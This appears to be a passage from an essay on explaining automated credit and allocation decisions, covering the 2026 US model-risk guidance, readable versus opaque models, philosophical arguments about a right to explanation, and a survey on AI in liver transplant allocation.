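On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which covers model testing, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other agencies, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also cancels the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

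Model validation has three main parts in the new guidance. For *conceptual soundness*, our lender would have to document why it chose its three conditions and the five-year limit for accounts. *Outcomes analysis* compares a model's outputs with what happened, as in the test on 1,000 past loans. *Ongoing monitoring* would show whether the rule still separates safer borrowers from riskier ones once applicants learn to space out their applications. Experts with enough independence and influence to get the model changed should critically examine all of this.

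These expectations are less binding than the duty to give reasons. The agencies think the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance might not cover our lender's rule, even at a large bank, because it excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule whose points a committee picked by instinct could be excluded for lacking such a theory, although it needs testing more than most. The applicant has a right to the reasons for the decision whether or not the guidance applies.

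An opaque model could do rather well under the guidance. The agencies list interpretability measures as one way to assess conceptual soundness, but a bank may find it more practical to compare the model with others. It might then have excellent documentation for its supervisors but no accurate reasons to give its applicants. If our lender has never tested its rule, it has the opposite problem, because it can state its reasons but has no test results to support the rule.

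The two demands also protect different people. The guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences, such as losses, errors in financial statements and poor management decisions. Our lender would have refused 340 people who repaid their loans, and in such an analysis they count mainly as lost business.

The April guidance does not cover language models or other generative AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners on 4 November 2026. This framework covers generative AI and systems that act by themselves, and it creates no new requirements. Examiners had already begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

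### Would readable models satisfy everyone?

Rudin would resolve this conflict by ending the use of opaque models for high-stakes decisions. A bank with a readable model can take its reasons from the same formula that its testers examine, without approximating them. She has suggested banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

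The weaker version seems hard to oppose. It would put the burden of proof on the bank, which has the data and can afford to try several models. Applicants and supervisors could then see how much accuracy a bank gains by using an opaque model, which people now debate mostly in general terms.

The stronger rule doesn't cover the hardest cases, in which the opaque model is better. Suppose an opaque model could approve 100 of the 340 wrongly refused borrowers without any additional defaults. Those 100 people would probably rather have the loan, even if they couldn't explain the decision. Rudin would reply that such gains are rare for credit data, and the pneumonia study and the shortened loan formula both support her. But her case for readable models then depends on the evidence about each kind of decision, and a bank with good evidence of a large gain would have a reasonable objection.

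A readable model also doesn't fully settle how to explain a decision. Our lender's rule is as readable as a rule can be, yet the two official methods could give different main reasons for a refusal when the lender changed only its points. A rule with hundreds of conditions would raise the same difficulties that Arkansas had.

### Asking more of machines than of people

A loan officer can't describe what her brain did when she refused an applicant. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people who demand to see an algorithm's workings often hold it to a standard no human could meet. They review evidence that human decisions are frequently opaque, even to the person making them.

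Zerilli and colleagues still want algorithms' decisions to be explained, in a way similar to how we explain people's. When we ask a loan officer why she refused a loan, we expect an answer in terms of what she believed and wanted, for example that she wanted to avoid a loss and thought the applicant had been borrowing too much. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of understanding behaviour the *intentional stance*. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of this kind are more useful than accounts of a program's internal structure.

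US credit law already applies the same standard to explanations of human and automated decisions. If an officer decides, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. If a computer scores the application and an officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed. In both cases the applicant can be given a reason such as "age of account", and neither the officer nor the bank has to describe the mechanism behind the decision.

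Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that a double standard is sometimes right. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and apply their argument to cases including automated transport.

One point in favour of their conclusion is that machines can go wrong in ways we don't expect. Beaudouin and colleagues mention an image classifier that can mistake a dog for a wolf because there is snow in the picture. If a person tells us an animal looked like a wolf, we can assume she was looking at the animal, but we can't assume this about the classifier, so we learn less from the same answer. A faulty model can also affect more people, because a bank can apply it to every applicant in the country, while a loan officer with odd judgment affects only the people who come to her desk.

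One could also hold a model to a stricter standard than a loan officer. A bank can rerun a model a thousand times with one fact changed, but it can't make an officer forget an applicant and decide again. If this check takes little effort and can expose discrimination, being unable to run it on loan officers is a weak reason not to run it on models.

The best objection to holding models to a higher standard than loan officers is that it could make decisions worse. A bank might respond to the extra requirements by going back to loan officers, who may be less consistent or more prejudiced than the model was. Anyone who defends a double standard therefore has to compare the model with the people who would replace it. The objection is strongest against expensive demands for every detail of a model and has little force against requiring a rerun that takes a few seconds.

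### A clear reason that makes no sense

An accurate notice may still confuse some applicants. The CFPB's commentary gives the example of a lender that refuses credit because of "age of automobile". The lender must disclose that reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are too complex for anyone to follow. It is *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rules but can't see why they make sense. A readable model solves the first problem but may not solve the second. For example, the rule "refuse anyone whose car is over ten years old" is easy to follow, but most people would still want to know why a lender uses it.

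They argue that we need the second kind of understanding to judge whether a rule is fair. Since the model itself may not provide it, they say developers should record what they were trying to predict, which data they chose and why, and what alternatives they rejected.

Their distinction fits the two demands on US banks well. The applicant learns which factors counted but has no right to be told why they matter. The bank's testers, who examine its assumptions and choices of data, are supposed to ask why. An explanation of the five-year condition may therefore exist in a file, but an applicant refused because of that condition will never see it. CK and many of SCHUFA's customers had a similar complaint.

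The main difficulty with this approach is that our sense of what is reasonable can be wrong. A lender can invent a plausible story for almost any correlation, for instance that people who keep old cars are short of money, or that they are careful with it. Machine learning is attractive partly because it can find accurate patterns that may have no obvious story. Records made while the developers were choosing the model are better evidence than a story told afterwards, but the developers still write them. The records would be more convincing alongside default rates that someone else could check.

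### Planning and objecting

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases an applicant's right to an explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. To look after their own interests, people have to be able to plan around the rules of institutions that make important decisions about them, and to hold those institutions responsible for treating them badly. On her view, they need explanations of both how the rules produced a decision and what justifies the rules.

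The US notice only partly serves these purposes. Our applicant can guess that she should make fewer applications, but without the limits she doesn't know whether to wait three months or three years. She can dispute an application that wasn't hers, but neither Regulation B nor the model-risk guidance gives her the justification she would need to challenge the five-year condition.

A critic could reply that she can benefit from the rule without understanding it. A what-if simulation would be enough for planning, and a supervisor or consumer organisation might handle objections better than she could, because it can see thousands of decisions rather than one. People rely on experts in this way when they take medicines or cross bridges, and the argument from reliability in medicine has the same structure.

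This is a serious objection, but it assumes that the expert will take up her case. If no expert does, errors can go unnoticed, as in Arkansas, where hundreds of people lost hours of care because of a software error that officials had not found. A supervisor worried about a bank's losses also has little reason to notice that the bank mistook one woman for a stranger with the same name. The woman is best placed to notice the mistake, but she can do so only if she knows which facts the bank used.

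The right to an explanation may also conflict with other people's interests, as with the 100 borrowers who would get loans only from an opaque model. Vredenburgh's argument gives explanation a weight of its own, so a small gain in accuracy shouldn't override it, but the argument alone doesn't establish how large a gain would be enough.

### Letting the standard vary

Beaudouin and colleagues doubt that there is one right level of explanation. They propose three steps. The first is to work out who wants the explanation, how the system is used, how much harm it could do and what the law requires. The second is to see what the available technical methods can provide. The third is to choose the form and detail of the explanation, taking account of its costs, including that of storing a record of each decision. In their view, an explanation is worth giving only if its total benefits to society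 exceed its total costs.

Their example is a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, so that she can take over. A full technical account would be useless to her at that moment. Engineers investigating a crash need that full account, and would learn very little from the driver's warning.

Scrutiny under the OCC's new framework also depends on the circumstances. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors examiners may consider, including how serious and reversible a decision is, how independently the system acts, and whether the bank can explain or trace its outputs. A simple program that can make payments might therefore deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated one that only helps staff draft documents.

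This flexibility is attractive because a mortgage calls for more effort than a phone contract of €10 a month. But a bank left to weigh the costs and benefits itself will tend to provide too few explanations, because it pays for them and the applicants receive most of the benefit. Some benefits are also nearly impossible to count. If lenders discriminate less because they know they must give reasons, as Congress hoped, the benefit consists largely of refusals that never happen.

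Applicants also need to know in advance what they can ask for. A possible compromise is to set a minimum standard and let any further requirements vary. US lending law already does roughly this. Every refused consumer can get specific reasons, whatever technology the lender used, while the amount of testing depends on the bank and the model. Someone could accept this arrangement and still think the minimum is too low.

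### What 172 people wanted from liver allocation

Perhaps the public should decide how much explanation matters. In a pilot study, *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues surveyed 172 laypeople in the UK, recruited through the online platform Prolific. According to the abstract, respondents "valued accuracy, impartiality, and consistency in a decision-maker, more than interpretability and empathy". About 69% found it acceptable to use AI in allocating livers, and 73% said it would not make them less likely to donate their organs.

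The word "decision-maker" matters because someone may want a surgeon or a committee to put accuracy first without having any view on what a patient who doesn't get a liver should be told. "Interpretability" is also an unfamiliar word with several meanings. A respondent who didn't care about seeing a formula might care a great deal about learning which of her medical records the computer had used.

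The survey is small, and people who answer questionnaires on Prolific may differ from the rest of the country. A larger survey could show whether most people would accept an AI system that allocates organs. If they would, a health service can worry less about losing donors. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues also think that confirmed public support would give such a system democratic legitimacy.

A survey can't show that accuracy and readability conflict in a particular case. If Rudin is right that a readable model would often be as accurate, people who put accuracy first often have no reason to choose an opaque one. A ranking by people who aren't waiting for a liver also can't settle what a hospital owes a patient who is. Most of those people will never need the explanation, but the patient may need it to discover that the hospital entered her blood test wrongly.

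The respondents' other answers also give them a reason to want more interpretability than they asked for. Most thought that gender, social disadvantage and past crimes should not affect who gets a liver, while urgency and years of life gained should. Someone has to check that the system follows these wishes. As with age in our loan rule, leaving gender out of the data doesn't ensure that it has no effect. The respondents might leave this check to experts, but the experts would need to find out what the decisions depend on.
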